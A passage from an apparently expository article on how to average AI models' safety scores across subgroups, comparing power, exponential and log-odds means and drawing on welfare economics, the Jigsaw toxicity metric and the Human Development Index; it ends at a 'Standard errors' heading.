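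Lambert and Zheng required only that a population with more unequal attainments than another also have more unequal shortfalls. No relative index, meaning one that stays the same when every value is multiplied by a constant, can guarantee this. This includes Atkinson's index, which is how far a power mean falls below the arithmetic mean, divided by the arithmetic mean. Absolute indices, which depend only on the differences between values, rank two populations the same way by attainments and by shortfalls when one distribution is unambiguously more equal. When neither is, even an absolute index can give opposite rankings. Among indices that can be broken down by subgroup, only the variance always meets the requirement.

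One option is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average safety score. Safety scores and failure rates then give the same ranking if the evaluator adds the same multiple to the average failure rate. But improving a model can lower its result. For example, if a model scores 0.60, 0.60 and 0.99 on three subgroups, subtracting 2.5 times the variance from the average gives 0.6455. If the best score rises to 1.00, the result falls to 0.6444.

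The variance also treats high and low outliers alike. Lambert and Zheng prove that an index which adds up a function of each value's distance from the mean can't both pass their test and be more sensitive to transfers among the worst off. The worst off have the lowest attainments but the highest shortfalls, so a formula that concentrates on the low end of the list picks out the worst off when applied to attainments and the best off when applied to shortfalls.

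Safety scores and failure rates can rank models consistently if each has its own formula. *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality* (2016) splits the consistency requirement into two conditions: that the two sides give the same ranking, which the paper considers compelling, and that the measures be identical, which it considers too demanding. Dropping the second condition removes every restriction on the choice of measure.

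For averages, the matching formula on the other side is easy to write down. García-Lapresta and Marques Pereira (2015), in *The dual decomposition of aggregation functions and its application in welfare economics*, define the *dual* of an average $M$ as

$$M^*(x) = 1 - M(1 - x).$$

The dual of the harmonic mean converts failure rates to safety scores, takes their harmonic mean and subtracts the result from 1. This gives 0.186 for A, 0.171 for B, 0.170 for C and 0.144 for D, the same ranking as the safety scores gave. An evaluator can always use the dual for failure rates. The mistake in practice is to apply the harmonic mean itself to both safety scores and failure rates.

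An average that is its own dual would avoid that mistake, but no such average consistently penalizes spread. Suppose that $M$ is its own dual and Schur-concave, and that the list $x$ is more spread out than $y$. Then $M(x) \le M(y)$. The failure rates $1 - x$ are also more spread out than $1 - y$, so $M(1-x) \le M(1-y)$. Since $M$ is its own dual, this means that $1 - M(x) \le 1 - M(y)$, or $M(x) \ge M(y)$. Therefore $M(x) = M(y)$, and spread has no effect on $M$. Replacing every score with the arithmetic mean then leaves $M$ unchanged, so $M$ is the arithmetic mean if it returns the common score whenever all scores are equal.

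Comparisons over time raise a similar problem. Permanyer argues in *Measuring achievement and shortfall improvements in a consistent way* that progress depends on whether one measures achievements or shortfalls, and found that the two measures often conflicted in census data from five African countries. Suppose a new version of a model raises the safety score from 0.98 to 0.99 on one subgroup and from 0.60 to 0.75 on another. The second subgroup's safety score improved more in percentage terms (25%, against 1%), but the first subgroup's failure rate fell more (50%, against 37.5%).

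### The exponential mean

The *exponential mean*, which economists call the Kolm-Pollak mean, penalizes spread and keeps nearly the same formula on both sides. For safety scores it is

$$E_k(x) = -\frac{1}{k} \ln\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i e^{-k x_i} \right),$$

where $k$ is a positive number that the evaluator chooses. To convert it to failure rates, substitute $x_i = 1 - f_i$. Each term becomes $e^{-k} e^{k f_i}$, and the common factor $e^{-k}$ comes out of the sum:

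$$E_k(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\left( -k + \ln \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{k f_i} \right) = 1 - \frac{1}{k} \ln\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i e^{k f_i} \right).$$

The last term is the exponential mean of the failure rates, with the sign of $k$ reversed. It always equals 1 minus the exponential mean of the safety scores, so both means rank any models the same way. With $k = 5$, the safety mean is 0.770 for A, 0.803 for B, 0.830 for C and 0.852 for D, and the failure mean is 0.230, 0.197, 0.170 and 0.148.

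The sides agree because the mean depends on differences between scores, which are the same size from either end. Power means depend on ratios, and these change completely: A's best and worst safety scores differ by a factor of 1.65 and its failure rates by a factor of 40. If every safety score rises by 0.05, so does the exponential mean. García-Lapresta and Marques Pereira note that, among averages that transform each value, take the arithmetic mean and transform back, only exponential means have this property. (The arithmetic mean is the limiting case as $k$ goes to zero.)

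A subgroup with score $x$ has an effective weight proportional to $e^{-kx}$, which is larger for weaker subgroups, so the mean passes the derivative test for Schur-concavity. The weight is also always positive, so raising a score never lowers the result, as it can when the variance is subtracted from the average. For small differences, the spread penalty is about $kv/2$, where $v$ is the variance. This penalty doesn't depend on the average score $m$, unlike the power mean's penalty of about $(1-p)v/(2m)$.

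The drawback is that $k$ has no familiar values like the exponents 1, 0 and −1. One way to interpret $k$ is that a score's effective weight doubles for every $\ln 2 / k$ by which the score is lower, which is 14 points when $k = 5$. The choice of $k$ can change the ranking. Among the first three models, the order is A, B, C when $k$ is below about 0.8 and C, B, A when it is above about 2.4, and B leads between those values.

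Sheriff and Maguire's 2013 paper gives a formula for the $k$ that most closely matches a given power mean. It multiplies the distance of the power mean's exponent from 1 by the sum of the values, then divides by the sum of their squares. For the four models, this gives $k = 2.3$ to match the harmonic mean of the safety scores and $k = 4.1$ to match the root mean square of the failure rates. The match is only approximate. At $k = 2.3$, the exponential mean of the safety scores ranks B just ahead of C, while the harmonic mean narrowly reverses that order. The formula also depends on which models are in the pool, so recalculating $k$ whenever a new model arrives could reorder the old ones, as min-max scaling can. It is therefore better to fix $k$ before testing.

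Absolute differences are a limited measure of inequality near the top of the scale, because the average of a bounded quantity restricts how unequal its values can be. *Inequality measurement for bounded variables* (2022) calls this the boundary problem. For scores between 0 and 1 with average $m$, the variance is at most $m(1-m)$, because $x^2 \le x$ for each score. This maximum is about 0.12 when the average is 0.86 but only about 0.02 when it is 0.98. A model that averages 0.98 may therefore have a small penalty because its scores had little room to differ.

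### Averaging the log-odds

Averaging the *log-odds*, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, also ranks models the same way whether the evaluator uses safety scores or failure rates. The evaluator averages the log-odds of the safety scores and converts the result back to a score. Replacing each score with the failure rate only changes the sign of the log-odds, so the result becomes 1 minus its former value. This average is its own dual, or *self-dual* in García-Lapresta and Marques Pereira's terms, so it can't consistently penalize spread.

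On scores above one half, it rewards spread:

| Model | Safety scores | Log-odds average | Exponential mean, $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | **0.961** | 0.770 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.66 | 0.899 | 0.803 |
| C | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| D | 0.90, 0.90, 0.78 | 0.868 | **0.852** |

Here A ranks first, with a value 10 points above its arithmetic mean. The odds of the averaged score equal the geometric mean of the safety scores divided by the geometric mean of the failure rates. A's geometric mean of safety scores is close to the others', so it ranks first because its geometric mean of failure rates is very low.

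The derivative of the log-odds is $1/(x(1-x))$, which is smallest at one half and grows toward both ends. When two subgroups both score below one half, the weaker one has the larger effective weight, as the Schur criterion requires. When both score above one half, the stronger one has the larger effective weight, so the average fails the criterion. A's third subgroup gets only 2% of the effective weight.

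Log-odds are useful for estimating an AI model's general tendency to respond safely, separately from the difficulty of the prompts, because in Zhang and colleagues' statistical model a harder prompt lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount. They are not suitable for an average meant to expose weak subgroups.

### SHARP

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) combines several of these averages. It tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models scored each response from 0 (no harm) to 1 on bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability.

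Within a category, the method uses root mean squares to combine a judge's ratings. It then combines the three judges with a function called log-sum-exp,

$$\tau \ln\left( \frac{1}{3} \sum_j e^{h_j/\tau} \right),$$

where $h_j$ is judge $j$'s harm score and $\tau = 0.20$. This is the exponential mean on the failure side, with $k = 1/\tau = 5$. If two judges see no harm and the third gives 0.60, the result is 0.40, twice the arithmetic mean of 0.20.

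Abhishek and colleagues combine the four categories by subtracting each harm score from 1 to get a safety value, multiplying the four values and taking the negative logarithm. They call the result cumulative log-risk. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents infinite values, it equals −4 times the logarithm of the geometric mean of the safety values. The method therefore uses an exponent of 2 and an exponential mean on harm but a geometric mean on safety, and each penalizes uneven results on the scale where it is used.

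The paper's main statistic for a model is the average log-risk over its worst 5% of prompts. Ranking models by this instead of by their average over all prompts swaps only one pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower overall average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463), but Gemini 1.5 Pro has a lower average on its worst prompts (3.50 against 3.78). The two models' confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so the swap may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is safest on both measures, although it was also one of the judges.

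Abhishek and colleagues overstate the difference. Their example of a "decision flip" is a pair of models that rank seventh and eighth on both measures. They also say that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but in every pair whose tail risks differ that much, the average risks differ by a factor of at least 2.8.

The paper also calculates the root mean square of the four harm scores, to compare an average of harm directly with an average of safety. On each average's worst 5% of prompts, the two averages rank 2 of the 55 pairs of models in opposite orders. Both pairs include Qwen3 235B, and the paper's resampling test could not distinguish the two models in either pair on log-risk.

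Varying $\tau$ from 0.15 to 0.25 ($k$ from about 6.7 down to 4) did not change the ranking on the worst prompts. Dropping either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reversed the order of three pairs of models.

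## Choosing how much the worst subgroup should count

The dominance test does not determine which of the three means to use. That choice has to be based on how people use the model or on a judgment about how much a gain in a weak subgroup is worth.

### The question each mean answers

The arithmetic mean is the probability of a safe response when a request comes from a subgroup picked at random. For model A, with scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, this is 0.860.

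The geometric mean reflects how likely a model is to handle every request safely when a user sends one from each subgroup. If the requests are independent, this probability is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.588 for model A, 0.596 for B, 0.572 for C and 0.632 for D. The geometric mean is the cube root of this probability, which is 0.838 for A.

For the harmonic mean, imagine that people in each subgroup keep asking until every subgroup has the same number of safe answers. Collecting $s$ safe answers from a subgroup with score $x_i$ takes about $s/x_i$ requests, so the share of responses that are safe is

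$$\frac{ns}{\sum_i s/x_i} = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/x_i} = \mathrm{HM}.$$

Getting 100 safe answers from model A in each subgroup takes about 101, 101 and 167 requests. That is 300 safe answers out of about 369 requests, or 0.814.

Small changes to these stories lead to different means. If a user sends three requests and each comes from a random subgroup, the probability that all three are safe is the cube of the arithmetic mean, which ranks models as the arithmetic mean does. If each user sends all three requests from a single subgroup, the share of users who see no failure is the average of $x_i^3$. This share is 0.719 for A and 0.572 for C. A scores higher because its failures mostly affect the same third of users. Ranking models by this share is equivalent to ranking them by the power mean with exponent 3, which favors models with uneven scores.

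The scenario behind the harmonic mean also assumes that people want a safe answer. It could fit speakers of different languages who need medical advice and ask again after a bad reply. But someone who wants instructions for fraud asks again after a refusal. If people seeking such instructions continue until every subgroup has the same number of unsafe answers, the overall share of unsafe responses is the harmonic mean of the subgroups' failure rates. This is only 0.015 for A, which ranks it first.

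Real users are unlikely to behave exactly as the geometric or harmonic mean requires, so an evaluator who prefers one of those means will usually need another argument for it.

### Adding up expected harm

Suppose a share $t_i$ of real requests comes from subgroup $i$, and each failure there does harm $h_i$. The expected harm per request is

$$\sum_i t_i h_i (1 - x_i).$$

This sum ranks models in the same order as an arithmetic mean of safety scores with weights proportional to $t_i h_i$. A low-scoring subgroup then counts for more only if its requests are common or its failures are severe.

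This is the best argument for the arithmetic mean. It is convincing if the evaluator knows the traffic shares, the test prompts resemble real ones, and each failure does the same harm regardless of how many others occur.

The last premise can fail in either direction. If a model reveals a dangerous recipe, the first leak may do most of the damage, so concentrated failures would be less harmful than the sum suggests. But a community that keeps getting harmful answers may suffer more from later failures than from the first, which would make concentrated failures more harmful. Traffic shares can also shift after release, especially if people look for the subgroups where the model fails.

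### When attackers choose the subgroup

An attacker who knows a model's weakest subgroup and can use it will send every request there. The model's lowest score then determines how often the attacks fail. C ranks first because its lowest score, 0.83, is higher than the other models' lowest scores.

Most attackers will know less than that. Suppose a share $q$ of them know the weakest subgroup and the rest pick one at random. The share of attacks that the model handles safely is

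$$(1-q)\,\mathrm{AM} + q \min_i x_i.$$

This is $0.86 - 0.26q$ for A, $0.86 - 0.08q$ for D and 0.83 for C. C overtakes A when $q$ is above 0.115 and overtakes D when $q$ is above 0.375. An evaluator who expects half of the attackers to be well informed should therefore rank C first, even though the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all put D ahead.

The argument depends on attackers being willing to switch subgroups. A person who wants malware gains nothing from learning that the model is weakest on hate speech. Switching is more plausible when the subgroups are different routes to the same goal, such as languages or ways of disguising a request. If the model refuses a request in Bengali, the attacker can try English. For harm categories, it makes more sense to take the lowest score over the attack methods within each category and then combine the categories by some other rule.

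A score based on single attempts can also make a strong subgroup look safer from attack than it is. If the model fails 1% of the time in a subgroup and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When uneven protection is bad in itself

If the subgroups are groups of people, an evaluator may object to a model that protects some groups much better than others, even if it has fewer failures in total. A power mean penalizes such differences only if its exponent is below 1.

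The drawback is that such an average can rank a model with more failures above one with fewer. The harmonic mean ranks C above A, although C fails 51 of the 300 prompts and A fails 42. Someone who cares only about the number of people harmed will reject that ranking, while someone who thinks the third group deserves better protection than a score of 0.60 may accept the nine extra failures. The argument shows that $p$ should be below 1, but how far below is a value judgment.

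The fairness argument is weaker for harm categories, because nobody is treated unfairly when a model handles privacy better than fraud. Balance may still matter for another reason, which economists call complementarity: if each user meets every category, a serious weakness in one may spoil the benefit of strength in the others. Fleurbaey (2018) notes in *On Human Development Indicators* that complementarity and aversion to inequality are formally the same, so one exponent can express either. An evaluator still needs to know which reason applies, because they may justify exponents of different sizes.

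### Asking how much a point is worth

Most people can answer a question about a trade-off more easily than they can choose an exponent. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on one subgroup and 0.60 on another, and retraining would raise the weaker score but lower the stronger one. How many points would the evaluator give up on the stronger subgroup to gain one point on the weaker one?

For small changes, the answer $r$ is the ratio of the two effective weights, $(0.90/0.60)^{1-p} = 1.5^{1-p}$. Solving for the exponent gives

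$$p = 1 - \frac{\ln r}{\ln 1.5}.$$

| Mean | Exponent $p$ | Atkinson's parameter | Points at 0.90 that one point at 0.60 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Geometric | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| No common name | −5 | 6 | 11.4 |

An evaluator who answers 2 should use an exponent of about −0.7, and one who answers 3 should use about −1.7. The last column gives rates for very small changes, but larger changes trade at different rates. At $p = -5$, a gain of a full point at 0.60 offsets a loss of 8.1 points at 0.90 rather than 11.4, because the stronger subgroup counts for more as its score falls.

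Atkinson's inequality-aversion parameter, which economists usually write as $\varepsilon$, equals $1 - p$. Zero means no concern for inequality, and higher values mean more concern.

An evaluator can also choose $p$ by asking which uniform score would be as good as a given set of uneven scores. Economists call this score the equally distributed equivalent, and for a power mean it is the mean itself. Under the harmonic mean, model A is as good as a model that scores 0.814 in every subgroup, so the evaluator would give up to 4.6 points of average score to remove the unevenness. An evaluator who considers A exactly as good as C, which scores 0.83 in every subgroup, should use a $p$ of about −0.33. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a tutorial for health economists, recommends this scale because the raw parameters are hard to interpret. Its example also eliminates dominated options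 before introducing a parameter.

The evaluator's first answer doesn't show which kind of average they have in mind, so it helps to ask about a second pair of scores. The three averages in the table all give 2.25, the harmonic mean's answer, for scores of 0.60 and 0.90. The table shows how many points at 0.99 one point at 0.95 is worth under each average.

| Average | Points at 0.99 that one point at 0.95 is worth |
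|---|---|
| Power mean of safety scores, exponent −1 | 1.09 |
| Exponential mean, $k = 2.7$ | 1.11 |
| Power mean of failure rates, exponent 1.58 | 2.56 |

Someone who values a point at 0.95 much more than a point at 0.99, because the failure rate is five times as high at 0.95, should average failure rates rather than safety scores. A power mean of safety scores would need an exponent of about −15.8 to make a point at 0.95 worth two points at 0.99, and that exponent would also make a point at 0.60 worth about 900 points at 0.90.

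### What surveys find

Health economists have asked the public how much the worst-off should count. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, asked people to choose between two government programs seven times. Program A always gave the richest fifth of the population seven more years of healthy life and the poorest fifth three. Program B gave the richest three years and the poorest eight at first, but the gain for the poorest shrank with each choice. Each person's value of $\varepsilon$ was determined by when they switched from B to A. Among 244 respondents, the median $\varepsilon$ was 10.95, which made a gain for the poorest fifth worth about seven times as much as the same gain for the richest.

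Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, repeated the survey with Americans and found a median of 9.1, again with a weight of about seven. But only 35 people gave the median answer. Of the 440 people who answered consistently, 33% favored gains for the richest. Another 41% chose program B even when it gave the poorest no more than program A did and gave the richest four years less. No average that rises with every score can represent that choice.

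Estimates also vary between studies. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 British studies, lists values of $\varepsilon$ from 5.76 to 28.9, along with two studies that found no aversion.

Copying these parameters into a safety evaluation would be a mistake. The American survey compared groups with 58 and 72 years of healthy life, a ratio of only 1.24, so producing a weight of seven takes a large negative exponent, −8.1. With safety scores of 0.60 and 0.90, the same exponent gives a weight of about 40. Keeping the weight at about seven would require an exponent near −3.9. It is more sensible to apply the answer to a trade-off question to a new scale than to apply the parameter, although the public's views on healthy life may be a poor guide to AI failures either way.

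### The axioms that lead to power means

So far, the exponent has been open but the family of averages has mostly been fixed. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, gives a set of axioms that only power means satisfy. In terms of safety scores, they are:

- **Monotonicity:** raising a score raises the average.
- **Symmetry:** exchanging two subgroups, along with their weights, changes nothing.
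- **Continuity:** a tiny change in the scores cannot make the average jump.
- **Independence:** if two models have the same score on some subgroup, the value of that shared score doesn't affect which model ranks higher.
- **Common scale:** multiplying all of both models' scores by the same number doesn't change their order.
- **Multiplicative linearity:** doubling every score doubles the average.
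- **Unit scale:** if every score is 1, the average is 1.

With three or more subgroups, the first four axioms imply that, for some function $f$, the weighted sum of $f(x_i)$ ranks the models. (Cousins derives this from the first three, but generalized Gini functions with positive, unequal weights satisfy those three and don't have this form.) Under the common-scale axiom, multiplying every score by $\alpha$ never changes the order, so $f(\alpha x)$ must be a stretched and shifted copy of $f(x)$. Only powers and logarithms have this property. The last two axioms put the result back on the original scale, which leaves the power mean.

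The transfer principle then restricts the exponent to $p \le 1$ for safety scores and $p \ge 1$ for failure rates. Cousins calls an average of something good "welfare" and an average of something bad "malfare", and argues that they are different measures. Subtracting from a constant converts one into the other only for the arithmetic mean and the two extremes, the lowest safety score and the highest failure rate.

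In other cases, the choice of constant matters. Subtracting the failure rate from 10 instead of 1 gives model A scores of 9.99, 9.99 and 9.60. Their harmonic mean is 9.857, and subtracting 9 to return to the usual scale gives 0.857, almost the same as the arithmetic mean of 0.860. A larger constant makes unevenness between subgroups count less. For a failure rate, 1 is at least a natural choice, because it is the highest possible value.

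Cousins concludes that power means are effectively the only reasonable family, which seems too strong for safety scores. The first axiom to question is the common-scale axiom. It makes sense for incomes, because switching from dollars to cents shouldn't affect a ranking. But a safety score is a share of prompts and has no unit to change, so halving every score describes two much worse models, which an evaluator could reasonably rank differently. Requiring instead that the ranking stay the same when the same amount is added to every score leads to the exponential mean.

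The independence axiom, that a subgroup on which two models score the same should not affect their ranking, is doubtful when attackers choose the subgroup. Suppose one model scores 0.60 and 0.95 on two subgroups, another scores 0.70 and 0.80, and both have the same score on a third. Half the attackers are informed and target each model's weakest subgroup, while the rest choose at random. If the shared score is 0.10, the informed attackers all choose the third subgroup, and the first model ranks higher because it does better against the random attackers. If the shared score is 1, the informed attackers choose the subgroups where the models score 0.60 and 0.70, and the second model leads by 0.767 to 0.725. The ranking should change here, because the shared score affects which subgroup the informed attackers choose. Ranking models by their lowest score alone also violates the axiom, so the lowest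 score is only a limiting case of the power means.

### The Jigsaw toxicity competition

The metric for a 2019 competition used a power mean with a strongly negative exponent, which is rare among published metrics. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, wanted classifiers to recognize toxic comments without treating words such as "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. More than 3,000 teams took part, using two million comments, according to Jigsaw's slides for the Data Council conference.

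The metric builds on the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text*, define three versions for comments that mention a particular identity:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and non-toxic comments that both mention the identity.
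- **BPSN AUC** compares non-toxic comments that mention it with toxic comments that don't. It is low when the classifier is too suspicious of the identity.
- **BNSP AUC** compares toxic comments that mention it with non-toxic comments that don't. It is low when the classifier misses abuse that mentions the identity.

MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of AI agents on past competitions from the website Kaggle, includes code for the final formula. It covers nine identities, including male, female, Black, white, Muslim and Jewish. If $m_{s,a}$ is version $a$ of the AUC for identity $s$, the final score is

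$$\frac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{overall}} + \frac{1}{4} \sum_{a=1}^{3} \left( \frac{1}{9} \sum_{s=1}^{9} m_{s,a}^{-5} \right)^{-1/5}.$$

The exponent of −5 applies across identities, while an arithmetic mean combines the three bias measures with the overall AUC. A classifier can offset a low BPSN result with a better overall AUC much more easily than it can offset poor results on one identity with better results on another. OpenAI's code rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 before computing the AUCs, which discards most of the ordering that an AUC measures. Intel later published its own code for the three bias measures, also with an exponent of −5.

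This exponent is less severe than it looks. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.80 for one identity and 0.95 for the other eight. The power mean is 0.924, only about 0.01 below the arithmetic mean of 0.933. The weak identity has 2.8 times the effective weight of each of the others, or 26% of the total instead of the 11% it has in the arithmetic mean.

The reason is that a classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, not 0. If we rescale the AUC so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1, then 0.80 becomes 0.60 and 0.95 becomes 0.90. With the same exponent, the weak identity now has 11.4 times the weight of each of the others. The mean, converted back to an AUC, falls to 0.903, so the choice of zero point can matter as much as the exponent.

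Borkan and colleagues warned that a single metric would probably hide essential information, and proposed a suite of five. Jigsaw still had to combine the measures into one score to choose the winner of its competition.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. UNDP converts each to an index between 0 and 1, using a logarithmic scale for income. In 2010, it replaced the arithmetic mean of the three indices with the geometric mean. UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) explains that the arithmetic mean had treated the three as perfect substitutes, so an equal gain in one could always offset a loss in another.

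In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion objected to the resulting trade-offs. He calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index constant if life expectancy fell by one year. The answer was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that shortened Zimbabweans' life expectancy by a year but raised their annual incomes by 52 cents would therefore raise the country's index. The implied value of a year of life was more than 17,000 times as high in the richest countries as in the poorest, although incomes were 460 times as high.

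The result arises because the geometric mean gives each index an effective weight proportional to its reciprocal. Compared with the arithmetic mean, this multiplies the value of a year of life by the income index divided by the life-expectancy index. In UNDP's 2023 figures for Benin, the two indices are 0.550 and 0.628, so a year of life is worth 12% less under the geometric mean. In 2010, UNDP took the lower bound for income from the lowest value observed in any country. Zimbabwe was the poorest country in the data, so its income index was close to zero, and a tiny rise in income could outweigh a large drop in life expectancy. Ravallion found that switching to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries, and that different bounds would have softened the effect.

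Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argues that a country should care more about a dimension when it does badly there. After an HIV epidemic, for example, health should become a higher priority, and the arithmetic mean can't reflect that. Rodríguez and Ravallion are both describing how the geometric mean gives priority to whichever index is lowest. After an epidemic that is health, but in Zimbabwe it was income.

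Safety averages can produce equally odd trade-offs. Suppose a model scores 0.05 on one subgroup and 0.90 on another. Under the geometric mean, raising the weak score to 0.06 offsets a fall in the strong one from 0.90 to 0.75. Under the harmonic mean, the same gain offsets a fall from 0.90 to 0.225. Few evaluators would accept the second trade-off, even if they were happy with how the harmonic mean treats scores of 0.60 and 0.90, where a small gain in the lower score offsets a loss 2.25 times as large in the higher one. An evaluator should therefore check the trade-offs at the lowest scores the models actually get.

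Sensible trade-offs don't guarantee sensible rankings, though. Ravallion proposed an alternative to the Human Development Index (HDI) to avoid its troubling trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the alternative's trade-offs are more sensible, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly.

UNDP still uses the geometric mean for the HDI, but it first combines the two education measures, adults' years of schooling and the years that children can expect, with an arithmetic mean (*Human Development Report 2025 technical notes*, 2025). UNDP considers it reasonable for one measure to substitute for the other because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to enroll every child. An evaluator could likewise use the arithmetic mean for closely related subgroups, such as email fraud and phone fraud, and a lower exponent across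 broader categories.

Fleurbaey defends the geometric HDI, but only if a score of zero means a situation so catastrophic that nothing else matters, because a single zero makes the whole average zero. For safety scores, a zero means that the model failed every test prompt in a subgroup. That might be disqualifying if the prompts asked for help with weapons, but disqualifying the model is harder to defend for a minor category with only a few prompts.

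## Handling zero scores and small samples

A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means 0, but in a small subgroup a zero can occur by chance. A model that responds safely to 10% of fraud prompts in the long run will fail all 25 prompts in a random sample about 7% of the time. Small samples also lower these two means when no score is zero, and they make every ranking less certain.

### Replacing or removing a zero

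The table shows the usual remedies for a model that scores 1 in four subgroups and 0 in the fifth. Smoothing replaces the score $k/m$, for $k$ safe responses to $m$ prompts, with $(k + \tfrac{1}{2})/(m + 1)$.

| Remedy | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Replace 0 with 0.01 | 0.398 | 0.048 |
| Replace 0 with 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| Replace 0 with 0.000001 | 0.063 | 0.000005 |
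| Drop the subgroup | 1 | 1 |
| Add 1 to each score, subtract 1 from the mean | 0.741 | 0.667 |
| Smooth, 25 prompts per subgroup | 0.447 | 0.089 |
| Smooth, 250 prompts per subgroup | 0.288 | 0.010 |

The evaluator's choice of floor decides the result. A model that scores 0.30 everywhere has a lower geometric mean than this model if the floor is 0.01 and a higher one if it is 0.001. A floor of 0.000001, which a programmer might add only to prevent an error, penalizes a zero very heavily.

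Dropping the subgroup is worse because it gives the model a perfect score. If the model then improved to one safe response in 25 on that subgroup, the subgroup would count again and the geometric mean would fall from 1 to 0.525.

De la Cruz and Kreft (2018), in *Geometric mean extension for data sets with zeros*, propose two requirements for a geometric mean modified to handle zeros. It should nearly match the ordinary geometric mean when there are no zeros, and it should never rise when scores fall or someone adds a zero. Adding 1 to every score fails the first requirement. It ranks model A (0.850) above model B (0.848), although B has the higher geometric mean and neither model has a zero. An older formula by Habib fails the second requirement. If a model scores 0.05 in three subgroups, adding a fourth with a score of 0 raises Habib's average from 0.05 to 0.079.

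De la Cruz and Kreft's own method adds the largest constant that changes the geometric mean of the positive scores by less than a chosen percentage. To compare several models, they use the smallest of the models' constants for all of them, so adding a model can change the others' results, as it can under min-max scaling. The method also fails for the model in the table, whose positive scores are all equal. No constant changes their geometric mean, so every constant qualifies and there is no largest one.

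Smoothing at least makes the replacement for a zero depend on the number of prompts. Similarly, when an instrument can't detect a component of a mixture, scientists commonly replace the zero with 50% to 70% of the detection limit, according to *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026). The lowest nonzero score on a test with $m$ prompts is $1/m$. If that counts as the detection limit, half of it is 0.02 for 25 prompts and 0.002 for 250. Smoothing gives almost the same values, 0.019 and 0.002.

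The dependence on sample size is partly reasonable, since 250 failures in a row are stronger evidence than 25. But it also lets a developer raise a bad model's average by testing it on fewer prompts. Smoothing is therefore safe only if every model gets the same prompts, and even then a zero lowers the average less in a small subgroup than in a large one.

None of these remedies adds information about the subgroup's true score. After 25 failures in 25 prompts, that score could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.11, and the model's geometric mean anywhere from 0 to 0.65. An evaluator who expects zeros might do better with an average that is less sensitive to them, such as the exponential mean. With $k = 5$, it gives this model 0.317, and replacing the zero with 0.01 raises that only to 0.326.

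### Using a pass mark instead

If a zero should disqualify a model, the evaluator can make that rule explicit by setting a pass mark, or minimum score, for each critical subgroup. The evaluator then reports any model that falls below a pass mark as failing and averages the scores of the remaining models. A pass mark also makes the choice of mean less important. If every subgroup has a pass mark of 0.80, switching among the three means can reverse the ranking of two passing models only if their arithmetic means are within 1.1 percentage points of each other.

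For a minor category with few prompts, it makes more sense to merge the category with a related one or to smooth its score.

Pass marks are sensitive to noise too. A model with a true score of 0.85 misses a mark of 0.80 on 25 prompts about 16% of the time. If it has the same true score in 12 independent subgroups, it misses at least one mark 88% of the time. To avoid some of these false failures, an evaluator can choose to fail a model only when the whole confidence interval for its score lies below the mark, but then more models that are truly below the mark will pass.

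### Why noise lowers the harmonic mean

Suppose a model's true score in a subgroup is $x$, meaning the share of all similar prompts that it would handle safely, and its observed score on $m$ prompts is $\hat{x}$. The observed score is right on average and has variance $x(1-x)/m$. Its reciprocal is not right on average. Expanding it around $x$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\hat{x}} \approx \frac{1}{x} - \frac{\hat{x} - x}{x^2} + \frac{(\hat{x} - x)^2}{x^3}.$$

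The middle term averages to zero, and the last one averages to the variance divided by $x^3$. The average reciprocal is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{x}\left( 1 + \frac{1-x}{mx} \right).$$

With 25 prompts, the inflation is 2.7% at $x = 0.6$ and 16% at $x = 0.2$. The second figure is too low. Computing the average directly from the binomial distribution, and leaving out the 0.4% of tests that produce a zero, gives 23%. (With the zeros included, the average is infinite.)

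Inflated reciprocals lower the harmonic mean. The effect is the spread penalty again, because chance differences make even scores look uneven. For $n$ subgroups with the same true score $x$, sampling noise adds a variance of about $(1 - 1/n)\,x(1-x)/m$. The harmonic mean's penalty is roughly the variance divided by the average score, so the bias is about

$$-\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{1-x}{m}.$$

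With 25 prompts per subgroup, model C's harmonic mean loses about half a percentage point. Its geometric mean loses half as much, and its arithmetic mean loses nothing.

The harmonic mean often has a similar bias for two models tested on the same prompts. With 100 prompts per subgroup, it is about 0.0014 too low for A and 0.0011 too low for C, which hardly affects the comparison. The bias matters more when one model was tested on fewer prompts than the other, or when a small subgroup has a very low score.

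### Standard errors

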